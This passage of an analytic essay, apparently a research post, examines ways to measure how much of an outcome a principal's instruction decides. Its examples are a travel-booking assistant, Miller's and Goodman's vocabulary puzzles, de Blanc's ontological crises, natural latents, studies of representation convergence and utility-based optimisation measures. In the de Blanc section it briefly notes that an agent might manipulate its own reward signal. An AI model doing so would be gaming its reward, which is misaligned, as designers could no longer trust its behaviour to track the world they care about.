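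A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* made the same complaint about measuring optimisation by surprise: "if you know everything, then nothing ever will be an optimizer". Another commenter replied that when we use Yudkowsky's measure, we assume no optimiser is present. But then we again have to work out what would have happened without one.

### The assistant that already knows

The hardest case for the measure is an assistant that predicts the traveller perfectly. Suppose it has handled the traveller's bookings for years and knows that the traveller wants to go to Lisbon this year and doesn't mind when. It would have booked Lisbon without being told. The traveller says "Lisbon" anyway, and the assistant picks week 3 at random.

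If the reference distribution is what the assistant would have done without the instruction, Lisbon already has a weight of 1. The word "Lisbon" then contributes zero bits, the week contributes three, and the traveller's share is 0. Yet the traveller's wishes completely determined the city, since the assistant would have known if they had wanted Athens and booked that instead. If the traveller had also wanted a particular week and the assistant had known that too, the total would have been zero bits and the share undefined, even though the traveller would have got exactly the trip they wanted.

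A second assistant might send everyone to Lisbon, whatever they want, and pick the week at random. Its default distribution is the same as the first assistant's, so the traveller again has zero bits out of three. The measure doesn't distinguish the two assistants, even though the first would have sent the traveller to any city on the grid they wanted.

If the reference distribution is what the assistant would have done without the message, specification bits measure what the message changed. They therefore measure communication, and a message that tells the assistant nothing new changes nothing. Control, however, depends on whether the result would have been different if the traveller had wanted something else. Bostrom's point about genies and sovereigns involves the same distinction. When a machine can predict the next command, the command adds little, but the person has not necessarily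 lost control.

Equal weights would give the traveller three bits with either assistant, which is too many for the second. The second assistant would still have booked Lisbon if the traveller had said "Athens". So the acceptable set shows that the result matched the traveller's instruction, but not that the result depended on it.

We could try to measure control by the mutual information between the city the traveller might have wanted and the city the assistant books. If the traveller was equally likely to want any of the eight cities, this is three bits for the first assistant and zero for the second, which separates them correctly. However, the measure needs a distribution over wishes, and a traveller who nearly always wants Lisbon would get only about half a bit with the first assistant. It seems wrong to say that people have less control over their holidays because they know what they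 like.

Empowerment, the measure that Csaky discusses, suggests a way to avoid estimating how likely each wish was. We could instead take the greatest mutual information that the traveller's wishes could have with the result. By this measure, the first assistant gives the traveller three bits of control over the city, however settled the traveller's tastes are, and the second gives none. But this number still depends on the list of cities, and it measures what the traveller could have brought about, not how much of this particular trip the instruction fixed.

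Control over the result can also come from a right to refuse. Suppose the first assistant prepares the Lisbon booking but pays only after the traveller says "yes". If the traveller says nothing, there is no trip, so by default Lisbon has zero weight and the "yes" has infinitely many bits. If the assistant has a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying by mistake without an answer, the "yes" has about ten bits. In both cases the assistant knows what the traveller wants, and the traveller goes to Lisbon. Whether the "yes" has zero, ten or infinitely many bits depends on what the assistant would have done without an answer.

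## Whose description of the world to use

So far, everyone measuring the traveller's share has described trips in the same terms, even when they disagreed about the level of detail or the weights. But a principal and an agent may use different concepts to describe the world. They can then disagree about what an instruction fixed, and one of them may lack the concepts to express it.

### Vocabularies that translate exactly

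A film director tells an effects studio that a scene must have both rain and wind or neither. She describes weather by whether it is hot, rainy and windy, which gives eight possibilities. Her instruction allows four of them but fixes none of the three features, since each can still be present or absent.

The studio's software also uses three features: hot, rainy and matching, where "matching" means that it is either both rainy and windy or neither. These distinguish the same eight possibilities, so either description translates exactly into the other. But in the studio's description, the instruction fixes one feature out of three. Counting features would therefore put the director's contribution at zero in her vocabulary and a third in the studio's.

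Measuring in bits avoids this problem. With equal weights, allowing four possibilities out of eight takes one bit and picking out a single one takes three, so the director's share is 1/3 in both vocabularies. Fixing a yes-or-no feature always leaves four of the eight possibilities, so a one-bit instruction can fix at most one such feature in any vocabulary of this kind, and may fix none. For example, "Make it windy" is also a one-bit instruction, and it fixes one of the director's features but none of the studio's.

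The two descriptions give the same number of bits only if they assign each outcome the same probability. Suppose the director treats rain and wind as independent, each with a chance of 1/4. Rain and wind then match with a probability of 5/8, so her instruction has about 0.68 bits. If the studio also treated its own features, "rainy" and "matching", as independent, with a chance of 1/4 each, the same instruction would have two bits.

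The example adapts one by the philosopher David Miller, who argued against measuring a theory's closeness to the truth by counting its errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) explains Miller's example. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. The theory that it is cold, rainy and windy makes one error, while the theory that it is cold, dry and calm makes three. Miller replaced "rainy" with "minnesotan" (hot if and only if rainy) and "windy" with "arizonan" (hot if and only if windy). In the new vocabulary, the first theory makes three errors and the second makes one.

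Logic alone doesn't favour either vocabulary. "Minnesotan" may seem like an artificial compound, but someone who grew up with Miller's words could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if minnesotan". The same is true of the studio's word "matching", since a scene is windy exactly when "rainy" and "matching" are both true or both false.

One reply is that some words pick out real divisions in nature and others don't. The philosopher David Armstrong left it to developed science to determine which. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the best candidates may be terms like "electron" and "mass", or something more abstract still. Such a vocabulary wouldn't favour the director over the studio, because it would contain neither "windy" nor "matching". Another reply is that the two vocabularies don't describe the same possibilities, because possibilities that are close together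 in one may be far apart in the other. This may defend the idea of closeness to the truth, but it doesn't affect specification bits, which depend only on weights, not distances.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised an earlier form of this worry with the invented word "grue". In a simplified version, something is grue if it is green before a certain date or blue from then on, and "bleen" is the reverse. Someone who grew up using these words would define "green" as grue before the date and bleen from then on. Suppose a homeowner with a green door tells a painter, "Keep the door the same colour." The homeowner, speaking ordinary English, wants the door to stay green, but a painter who thinks in terms of grue would conclude that it should turn blue on the date. They could translate each other's words perfectly and still disagree about which outcomes are acceptable, because what counts as "the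 same" depends on each person's concepts.

### Translations that lose detail

Most translations between a layperson's terms and a specialist's are inexact. Suppose the homeowner recognises eight colours and asks for a white wall. The painter's tinting machine can make about a million mixtures (2²⁰), and half of them look white to the homeowner. She sees every mixture as one of her eight colours, with many mixtures to each colour.

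If the painter has weights for the mixtures, we can work out weights for the homeowner's colours. Let f(x) be the colour she sees in mixture x. The weight of colour y is then the total weight of the mixtures that look that colour to her:

$$P_{\text{her}}(y)=\sum_{x:\,f(x)=y}P_{\text{painter}}(x)$$

If all mixtures have equal weight, white has a weight of 1/2, and her instruction contains one bit in either vocabulary. In her terms, the result is "white", so the total is also one bit and her share is 100%. In the painter's terms, the result is a particular mixture, so the total is 20 bits and her share is 5%. Both accounts are true, since she chose the colour in her terms but left the painter more than half a million colours to choose from in his.

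Weights on a coarse description don't determine weights on a finer one without a further assumption. If the homeowner gives her eight colours equal weights, white has a weight of 1/8, but we still have to choose how to divide that 1/8 among the white mixtures. If we divide it equally, her share is 3 bits out of 22, or about 14%, in the painter's terms, and still 1 in her own.

The arithmetic is the same as for refining a grid, but here neither the homeowner nor the painter has chosen a level of detail. The homeowner can't see the differences between mixtures, so she can't simply decide to take them into account. If the wall turns yellow in the sun after a year, she may discover that the painter settled something she had no word for.

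### Concepts that cut across each other

In the paint example, the homeowner's "white" corresponds to a definite set of the painter's mixtures. But when the categories in two descriptions only partly overlap, an instruction given in one may not correspond to any set of categories in the other.

Suppose an accountant at the travel agency sees only the week of each trip. The accountant then has eight cells, one for each week, and each contains one trip to Lisbon and seven trips elsewhere. No combination of weeks contains exactly the trips to Lisbon, so the accountant can't give the instruction a weight.

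Mathematicians handle such sets with inner and outer measure. The inner measure is the weight of the largest group of whole cells that fits inside the set, and the outer measure is the weight of the smallest group of whole cells that covers it. No week consists entirely of Lisbon trips, so the inner measure of "Lisbon" is zero. Every week includes a Lisbon trip, so covering the set takes all eight weeks, and the outer measure is 1. The accountant's weights are consistent both with an agency that sends everyone to Lisbon and with one that sends hardly anyone there, so the instruction could have any number of bits from zero to infinity.

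The range is narrower when the two sets of concepts partly match. Suppose someone sorts the eight cities into Portugal (Lisbon and Porto), Athens and everywhere else, and the traveller says "Lisbon or Athens". If every city has a weight of 1/8, the inner measure is 1/8, for Athens alone, and the outer measure is 3/8, for Athens and Portugal. The instruction therefore has between about 1.4 and 3 bits. It would have 2 bits for someone who could tell Lisbon from Porto.

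The traveller and the accountant could combine their concepts and recover the original grid, in which "Lisbon" is a row. But they would also have to weight each combination of city and week, and their separate weights for cities and weeks don't determine these joint weights. If cities and weeks are independent, the traveller's share is one half, as before. If the agency goes to each city in a different week, each city and each week can still have a weight of 1/8, but naming the city also determines the week, so the total is three bits and the traveller's share is 1.

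### Replacing the model behind a goal

A mismatch can also arise within a single agent when it learns more about the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) considered an agent whose goal refers to its ontology, the objects and properties it uses to describe the world. If the agent replaces its ontology with a more accurate one, the goal may no longer be defined. His example is an agent that learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of the movement of atoms. In a quantum ontology, atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, so it isn't obvious which states meet the goal.

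Defining the goal by what the agent perceives, such as a reward signal, avoids the problem because the set of possible perceptions stays the same. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world itself, and the agent might manipulate the signal.

He instead proposed translating the goal. His models have a finite number of hidden states. The agent's actions move the model from state to state, and each state produces observations with certain probabilities. A map φ assigns each new state a probability distribution over the old states, and the value of a new state is the average value of the old states to which it corresponds:

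$$U_{\text{new}}(s)=\sum_{t}\varphi(t\mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(t)$$

To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a map in the opposite direction, so that each model can simulate the other. If we translate a state from the new model to the old one, predict there what an action will do and translate the prediction back, we should get nearly the same answer as the new model gives directly. The translated models should also predict nearly the same observations. He measures the mismatches by Kullback–Leibler divergence and chooses the pair of maps that minimizes their sum. This method doesn't use the names of the states, so a perfect pair of maps exists if the two models differ only in their labels, as in the weather example.

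His test case is an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five locations. The best of ten computer searches matched the new ends with the old ends, the new second location with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle location almost evenly between the old second and third. The translated goal is still to stand at the right end, which seems correct.

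The procedure gives less tidy answers for bits. If the five new locations have equal weights, adding up their contributions gives the four old ones about 20%, 30%, 30% and 20%. "Stand at the right end" therefore has about 2.3 bits, compared with two when the agent gave the four old locations equal weights. "Stand in the second location" is harder to interpret, because the middle location in the new corridor only half satisfies it. Counting half of that location's weight gives about 1.7 bits, but then the acceptable set is no longer just a set of outcomes.

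De Blanc called the method ad hoc. It covers only finite models and would take too much computation for large ones. It also requires the models of both ontologies to have the same possible actions and observations.

### Natural latents

One might reply that the problem will mostly disappear in practice, because capable agents that deal with the same world will arrive at the same important concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result that makes part of this argument precise. It concerns two agents whose models contain latent variables, which are quantities the agents infer but don't observe, such as the temperature of a gas. The result addresses when one agent can be sure that its latent variable is a function of the other's, whatever latent variable the other uses.

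Suppose two people build models to explain a traveller's photos, which are split into two batches, one from each half of the trip. The theorem assumes that both people agree on this split and on the probability of every possible pair of batches. It also assumes mediation, which means that once we know the value of a person's latent variable, one batch gives no further information about the other. A latent variable is natural if it also satisfies redundancy, meaning that either batch is enough to determine it. The city is a natural latent if it is all that the two batches have in common and can be identified from either one.

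Under these assumptions, the first person can guarantee that the second person's latent variable determines hers if and only if hers is natural. Naturalness is enough because both batches reveal the city, and the second person's variable has to account for all the information the batches share. It must therefore determine the city.

For the converse, the second person could use the whole first batch as a latent variable, because once we know the first batch, we can't learn anything more about it from the second. The whole second batch would also work. So a concept that is a function of every permitted variable must be a function of each batch alone, which is the redundancy condition.

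The result also holds approximately. In an example by Wentworth and Lorell, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two majorities nearly always agree. On average, seeing one batch leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The theorem implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

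This helps with an instruction like "Lisbon". If the photos also show the season, the city alone no longer explains everything the batches share, so it isn't a natural latent. But each batch reveals the city, so any variable that does explain everything they share must still determine the city. The agent would therefore have some counterpart to the traveller's word.

The theorem is less useful for the rest of the result. If only one photo shows the room number, the room is not redundant, so the agent's model need not include it, even though the total bits may count it. Natural latents also don't always exist. An exact one requires a quantity that can be determined with certainty from each batch, and the batches must be independent once that quantity is known. Wentworth and Lorell say that most interesting cases are only approximate.

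The assumption that both people make the same predictions is also strong. Before a booking, the traveller and the agent usually assign different probabilities to how the trip will go. The theorem assumes shared probabilities and derives shared concepts from them, so it can't explain where the shared probabilities would come from.

### Do learned concepts converge?

Wentworth and Lorell think that minds largely converge in practice. Babies, for example, can learn a word from a few uses of it, so they must already have narrowed down what it might mean. For AI, Wentworth and Lorell cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, neural networks converge on a common way of representing the world as they become more capable.

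The most direct support comes from *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, in which Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to translate embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text) from one model to another without paired examples. For each pair of models, they took embeddings of a million passages from one model and of a million different passages from the other. They trained a network to map both sets into a shared space, so that a translated embedding would look like a real one and would return to its starting point when translated back.

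A translated embedding counted as a success if, out of 8,192 candidates, it lay closest to the other model's embedding of the same text. For 20 translations among five models, the success rate ranged from 82% to 100% on the kind of text used in training. Between GTE and Stella, every text matched even without translation, but from Granite to GTR, translation raised the rate from 0% to 99%. Translation worked much less well on medical records, which were not in the training data. The rate from Granite to GTR fell to 60%, and the rate from GTR to E5 was only 1%. A shared structure that works for everyday questions may therefore be a poor guide in a specialist field, where delegation is often most useful.

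Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the earlier evidence for convergence was a statistical artefact. They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with matching texts. Models that represent each input with a longer list of numbers tend to get higher similarity scores by chance, and models with more layers offer more chances to find a high score. To correct for both, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the texts among the images and measured how much similarity remained.

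The correction reduced the correlation between a standard measure of overall similarity and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. But the correlation stayed near 0.85 when the measure covered only whether models agreed on which items were each other's nearest neighbours. These figures measure how closely agreement tracks capability, not how much the models agree. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which things are alike, but not on how far apart they are.

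Later work disputes where to draw this line. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds convergence in the links that connect a whole collection of items, not just in local neighbourhoods, but the convergence weakens as the test requires closer agreement on distances. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting for the choice of the best-matching layers can remove the trend in overall similarity, so they consider global convergence an open question. The disagreement about distances may not matter much for specification bits, which depend only on which outcomes fall in which cell. But people who agree that two shades are similar can still disagree about whether both are white, and so sort them into cells differently.

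Some of the similarity also seems to have little to do with learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which covers language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, reports a similarity of 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. Some of the untrained models' similarity may be the chance similarity that Gröger and colleagues correct for. The trained models were also most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. So models can represent a question similarly without agreeing on how to answer it.

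If the principal is a person, convergence among models isn't enough to justify using their description of the world. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 language models 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", and asked for four properties or associations for each. They sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, feelings and other internal states, social life, and word associations. For each noun, they compared how often each category came up in the models' answers and in people's. The best model's average correlation with people was about 0.37, while two groups of people would reach about 0.97. In a second experiment, the corresponding figures were 0.33 and 0.91. Larger models were not reliably closer to people, and the models were much more like one another than like people.

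The models did far better when the researchers named the concepts. When models rated 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, such as emotion and colour, the best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, against a ceiling of about 0.89. Larger models did better. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) found a similar but weak trend when five models and 20 people rated 766 words on ten dimensions. Model size accounted for about 16% of the variation in similarity to people, and the improvement was uneven across dimensions.

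I think the contrast in Chlapanis and colleagues matters most for delegation. A model may understand the concepts named in an instruction nearly as well as a person does, but fill in the rest using different associations. It might then make the choices the principal left open based on distinctions she wouldn't have drawn, even though her words would translate well.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the more basic objection that similarity scores can't show what a representation is about. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. If a model's internal state responds to Lisbon and occasionally to pictures of Porto at dusk, the state might represent Lisbon and sometimes be mistaken, or it might correctly represent "Lisbon or Porto at dusk". Two models' patterns could match under either interpretation. Goodman's example has the same structure, because everything anyone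 saw before the date fits both "green" and "grue".

### The weights that remain

If the principal and the agent came to share every concept they need, as the optimists expect, both could express the instruction as a set of cells, and its inner and outer measures would be equal. If they also counted the same distinctions, the homeowner and the painter would no longer get different shares just because only one of them could tell the mixtures apart.

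They could still disagree about the weights. On the Lisbon grid, the traveller's share was one half with equal weights but a quarter with weights based on an agent that books Lisbon half the time anyway, even though "Lisbon" meant the same thing in both cases.

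## Counting only the differences someone cares about

Even when the traveller and the agent share every concept, the total bits still include differences the traveller doesn't care about, such as the colour of the hotel towels. An obvious fix is to merge outcomes the traveller values equally into indifference classes. These classes form a partition as long as "equally good" is transitive, meaning that if A is as good as B and B as good as C, then A is as good as C.

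Suppose the traveller cares only about the city and whether the week is one of two school-holiday weeks. Each city then has one class of two trips and one class of six. If week 3 is outside the holidays, Lisbon in week 3 belongs to a class with 6 of the 64 trips, so its total is −log₂(6/64), or about 3.4 bits. "Lisbon" still accounts for three bits, which is now 88% of the total instead of half. If the agent had picked a holiday week, the total would have been five bits and the share 60%. Splitting each trip by hotel or towel colour changes none of these figures, provided the weights of the parts add up to the weight of the original trip.

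The acceptable set must also consist of whole classes. If the traveller says "Lisbon, week 3" but would be equally happy with any of the six quiet weeks there, the instruction has six bits while the result has only 3.4, which gives a share of 176%. Widening the acceptable set to all six weeks avoids this.

*Measuring Optimization Power* contains a physical version of the idea. Suppose someone forces the switch that decides the world's fate into the safe position without knowing how it was set before. The second law of thermodynamics requires the bit of disorder removed from the switch to go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat, but nobody cares about the photon. Yudkowsky thought that optimisation generally works by moving disorder out of the variables we care about and into the rest, and that we could never optimise anything if our preferences didn't divide the world this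 way.

### Caring about very little, or about everything

With indifference classes, the share is 1 whenever the traveller doesn't care about anything the instruction left open, even if the instruction carries little information. "Anywhere but Athens" carries only 0.19 bits. But if the traveller cares only about avoiding Athens, there are just two classes, Athens and everywhere else, and the instruction determines which one the result falls in, so the share is 1.

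This is defensible, because the traveller did settle everything that mattered to them. But it also means people can raise their share by caring about fewer differences. If the traveller says "Lisbon" and then stops minding about school holidays, the share rises from 88% to 100%, even though the word and the booking are the same. If they stop minding about the city as well, only one class remains, so the total is zero bits and the share is undefined.

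The opposite problem arises if the traveller cares slightly about everything. If they would pay a cent to swap any trip on the grid for the next one up in their ranking, no two trips are tied, so every class is a single trip and the share is back to one half. If they also have a slight preference among the 64 hotels, the share falls to a quarter. Most people are probably closer to this case than to indifference, because two trips are rarely equally good.

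Ignoring small differences, such as any under €10, may not give a consistent partition of outcomes into cells. Suppose three otherwise identical trips cost €600, €606 and €612. The traveller ignores each €6 difference but prefers the €600 trip to the €612 one. If the first two share a cell and the last two share a cell, then all three do, even though the traveller distinguishes the first from the last. The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce introduced orderings of this kind, called semiorders, in 1956. Fixed price bands would give a partition, but a band that ended at €600 would separate €599 from €601 while treating €601 and €609 as the same.

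### Options that the traveller can't rank

Preferences can also be incomplete, meaning that someone can't rank two options but doesn't consider them equally good either. Suppose the traveller can't rank Lisbon against Athens. The agent then offers the same Lisbon trip with a €50 voucher. The traveller prefers Lisbon with the voucher to Lisbon without it, but still can't rank either Lisbon trip against Athens.

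The traveller therefore has no preference between Athens and either Lisbon trip, but does prefer Lisbon with the voucher to plain Lisbon. This lack of preference isn't transitive, so it doesn't sort the three options into cells. Merging every chain of unranked options would put all three in one cell, and the choice among them would count as zero bits, even though the traveller would never throw the voucher away.

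A stricter rule merges two options only if they compare in the same way with every other option. Lisbon with the voucher beats plain Lisbon but doesn't beat Athens, so each option gets its own cell, and with equal weights a booking has 1.58 bits. If the agent withdraws the voucher, nothing separates plain Lisbon from Athens, so they merge. The total for a trip to Athens then falls to zero because the agent withdrew an offer that the traveller never took up.

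It seems better to merge options only when the traveller positively regards them as equal. One test is whether adding a small bonus to either option would settle the choice. The €50 voucher didn't settle it here, so Lisbon and Athens are not merged. People may also be least willing to delegate a choice between options they can't compare, which is another reason to keep such options separate. But we would have to test a great many pairs, and most would turn out not to be exact ties.

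### Other people's preferences and the remaining weights

A booking affects other people besides the traveller, even when the traveller has complete preferences and plenty of exact ties. Suppose one hotel in eight pays the agency a commission, in every city and every week. The agency may care only about whether the hotel pays, so its partition has two cells, and "Lisbon" gives no information about which cell the booking falls in. If we combine the agency's partition with the traveller's, a quiet week in Lisbon at a hotel that pays commission has 6.4 bits, and the traveller's share falls from 88% to 47%.

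Counting only the principal's preferences works if we want to know how much of what mattered to the traveller was the traveller's own decision. It works less well in a dispute about the commission. Yudkowsky's photon is harmless because it flies off into empty space, but the details a traveller leaves open can affect other people who do care about them. If the traveller doesn't mind when the plane leaves, the agent may pick a 3 a.m. departure that wakes people near the airport.

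The traveller's preferences determine the classes but not their weights. With equal weights on the 64 trips, the quiet weeks in Lisbon get a weight of 6/64. With equal weights on the traveller's 16 classes, they get 1/16, so the total is four bits and the traveller's share is 75%. If the agent by default never books holiday weeks, the share is 100%. The construction that could give the traveller any share on the original grid still works here, because "Lisbon" leaves open one difference the traveller cares about.

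### From bits to utility

Indifference classes also ignore how much someone cares. A post on *How to measure optimisation power* objected that a count of bits measures how hard a solution is to find but not how good it is. An AI might find a solution that takes ten thousand more bits than the best human one but is only slightly better. A commenter replied that this is a property of the problem. If half of all solutions are within 1% of the best, one bit is enough to find one of them, and another hundred bits will hardly improve the result.

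A utility function records how much someone cares by giving each outcome a number, so that the person prefers whichever gamble has the higher average utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such a function exists for anyone whose preferences between gambles meet a few conditions. One condition is that the person can rank any two options, so incomplete preferences are a problem here too.

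Suppose Lisbon is worth 80 points more to the traveller than any other city, and a quiet week is worth 20 points more than a holiday week. To simplify the arithmetic, we now treat the other seven cities as tied. If a holiday week outside Lisbon scores 0, a quiet week in Lisbon scores 100. We could double every score, or add 500 to each, and still describe the same preferences. Lisbon would still matter four times as much as a quiet week, because both changes preserve the ratios of differences in utility. Only these ratios are meaningful.

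We can build a share from such ratios. With equal weights, a random trip averages 25 points, a random trip to Lisbon averages 95, and Lisbon in week 3 scores 100. The traveller's instruction accounted for 70 of the 75 points gained over a random trip, or 93%. If the agent had picked a holiday week, the trip would have scored 80. The instruction would still have added 70 points, but the agent's choice would have removed 15, making the traveller's share of the 55 points gained 127%. This is a reasonable way to describe who helped and who did damage, but a strange way to measure who decided.

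This share needs a default, which is 25 points here. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* instead tries measuring utility from the worst outcome. It takes the fraction of the expected utility above the worst that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one that occurred, and converts that fraction to bits. In the example, quiet weeks in Lisbon contribute 9.4 of the 25 points, so the booking scores 1.4 bits.

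Adding an outcome that can't happen can change the score. If the list includes a plane crash with a utility of −10,000 and a probability of zero, every trip is at least 10,000 points above the minimum, quiet weeks in Lisbon supply only 9.4% of the new total, and the score rises to 3.4 bits. By the post's own definition, the score approaches Yudkowsky's, which uses only the ranking, as the disaster gets worse, although the post says it would approach zero. A plain percentage of the distance from worst to best has the same problem, since adding the crash would move a quiet week in Athens from 20% to over 99%.

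Another option is to convert utility into bits directly. John Wentworth showed that if we assign each outcome a probability that doubles with every extra point of utility, then maximising expected utility is equivalent to minimising cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly one distribution predicts another. However, one bit then equals one point of utility, so the best trip is 100 bits better than the worst if the scale runs from 0 to 100, but only one bit better if it runs from 0 to 1.

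### Seven requirements

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Optimisation Measures*, looked for a measure based on utility that could do for optimisation what Shannon's did for information. The measure would compare a default distribution with the distribution that a plan leads to. They wanted it to have seven properties:

- Continuity: small changes in the probabilities or utilities cause only small changes in the score.
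- Invariance under positive scaling: doubling every utility leaves the score alone.
- Invariance under translation: so does adding the same amount to every utility.
- Zero for unchanged expected utility: a plan that does exactly as well as the default scores zero.
- Strict monotonicity: a plan with a higher expected utility always gets a higher score.
- Convex-linearity: if a coin toss decides between two plans, the score is the average of their scores. This holds exactly when the score of a plan is an average of scores for single outcomes, just as entropy is an average of surprisals.
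- "Interesting and not weird": the measure shows something that is hard to see from the utilities themselves, and impossible disasters don't affect it.

They proved that a measure has the first six properties only if it is a rescaled expected utility:

$$\text{score}=\frac{E_{\text{plan}}[u]-E_{\text{default}}[u]}{k}$$

Here u is the utility function and k is a positive unit that can depend on the default and the preferences. The proof starts from convex-linearity, which gives every outcome its own score. By strict monotonicity, averages of these scores rank plans in the same order as averages of utility, which is possible only if the scores are a rescaled and shifted copy of the utilities. The requirement about unchanged expected utility then determines the shift.

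The traveller's booking gained 75 points over the default. It scores 0.75 if k is the gap between the best and worst trips, and 3.75 if k is the gap between a quiet week and a holiday week. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel took the theorem as moderately strong evidence that the first six properties rule out the seventh, but acknowledged that k might depend on the default in some more revealing way.

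One candidate, not in their post, is the standard deviation of utility under the default. The booking then scores about 2.7, and an impossible plane crash does not affect the score. A crash with a default probability of 1 in 10,000 would still reduce the score to about 0.7. If every default outcome is equally good, the standard deviation is zero and the score is undefined.

The choice of k doesn't affect a share, because k cancels when we divide one gain by another. The traveller's 93% is the same whatever the unit, but it still depends on the default, as the share in bits did.

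Earlier measures each lack at least one of the six properties. Suppose the default makes three outcomes equally likely, with utilities of 0, 3 and 4. Yudkowsky's measure gives 0.58 bits to a plan that is sure to get 3, but 0.79 bits to a coin toss between 0 and 4, which is worse on average. Leaving the default alone gets 0.72 bits. Alex Altair's 2012 suggestion, adapted to this setting, divides the change in expected utility by the size of the default's expected utility. The traveller's booking then scores 3, but adding 100 points to every trip lowers the score to 0.6.

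| Measure | Properties it gives up |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's ranking | Continuity, zero for unchanged expected utility, strict monotonicity |
| Utility above the worst outcome | The same three, and impossible disasters affect it |
| Altair's ratio | Invariance under translation |
| Garrabrant's least disturbance | Convex-linearity |

### The least disturbance that does as well

The last row is a proposal by Scott Garrabrant that MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel describe. It starts from disturbance, which is how far a plan moves the probabilities away from the default, whatever anyone wants. The plan's score is the smallest disturbance that would have achieved at least as high an expected utility:

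$$\text{score}=\min_{P'}D(P\,\|\,P')\quad\text{over all } P' \text{ at least as good as the plan}$$

P is the default distribution and D is relative entropy. An agent that greatly disturbs the world to get a result that a small disturbance would have matched gets credit only for the small one. If a plan makes things worse, its score is negative, and the size of the score is the smallest disturbance that would bring things back to where they started.

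Suppose the traveller only wants to reach Lisbon, which has a default chance of 1/8. A plan that raises the chance to 50% scores 0.46 bits, and one that raises it to 87.5% scores 2.1 bits. Tossing a coin between the default and the 87.5% plan also gives a 50% chance, so convex-linearity would require a score of about 1.05 bits. The measure lacks this property, so a plan's score is not an average of scores for single outcomes.

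The measure does handle a case that the indifference classes could not. It is continuous, so a preference worth one cent can't suddenly double the score. Splitting trips by towel colour doesn't affect the score either, because the smallest sufficient disturbance doesn't change the proportions of the colours.

A plan that is certain to reach Lisbon, however, has an infinite score, because this form of relative entropy is infinite whenever the plan rules out something the default allowed. If we swap the two distributions in the formula, the plan scores three bits, the same as the instruction "Lisbon", but the score no longer changes continuously with the traveller's preferences. A plan that is certain to book Lisbon in week 3 scores three bits if the traveller doesn't care about the week, but six if they prefer week 3 by even a cent.

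A commenter on *Optimisation Measures* doubted whether the score should follow expected utility. A menial job may bring in more money than an armed robbery, but robbing someone and getting away with it might well take more optimisation. One reply was that we may want to credit only useful optimisation. No choice of formula will settle this disagreement, which is about whether to measure how hard a result is to achieve or how much someone wants it.

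### Later attempts

Work since 2023 has mostly replaced the question with a narrower one. The 2024 post *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* explains that a ranking alone can't tell us, for example, whether an even chance of someone's first or third choice is better than a 90% chance of their second and a 10% chance of their fourth. Converting ranks into bits with Yudkowsky's formula gives an answer, but only by treating the bits as if they were utilities.

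MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a given goal than by assuming it acts at random. To avoid depending on the scale of utility, they find the most random behaviour that achieves each level of success the system could have, then use whichever of these best predicts what the system does. A mouse that can go left or right scores one bit if it always goes towards the cheese, and about 0.28 bits if it does so 80% of the time.

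An agent that always books the city the traveller names would score three bits on the 64-trip grid, whichever week it chose. This matches the specification bits because the comparison with random behaviour weights every available action equally. The score doesn't measure benefit, since a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores one bit. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends heavily on which variables one looks at and may depend on how finely one divides them.

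*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) measures a person's power in bits, based on how likely they would be to achieve each of their possible goals. Probabilities run from 0 to 1, so there is no arbitrary scale. Under one of the paper's axioms, adding an unreachable goal must not change the score. But another axiom makes the score depend only on how attainable the goals are, so a goal the traveller doesn't care about counts as much as an equally attainable one they value highly. Listing "Lisbon in a red hat" as a further goal would increase the traveller's measured power.

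The most recent proposal keeps utility and chooses better reference points. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, reject the best case as a reference because falling short of it may do no harm. They reject the worst case because it describes a malicious agent, whereas they worry about agents whose goals merely have nothing to do with ours. They use two other values instead. The baseline value is what the designer can expect if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is what the designer can expect from a course of events that is unrelated to their preferences and has the shortest possible description as a program. The severity of a loss is then

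$$\frac{V_{\text{baseline}}-V}{V_{\text{baseline}}-V_{\text{orthogonal}}}$$

where V is the value the designer can expect with the agent. A robot that knocks over a vase scores just above zero. Their main example is the computer game Minecraft, in which a player has spent a long time building a city. Replacing the city with random blocks would score about 1. A city of giant spiders, for a player who is afraid of them, would be worse still.

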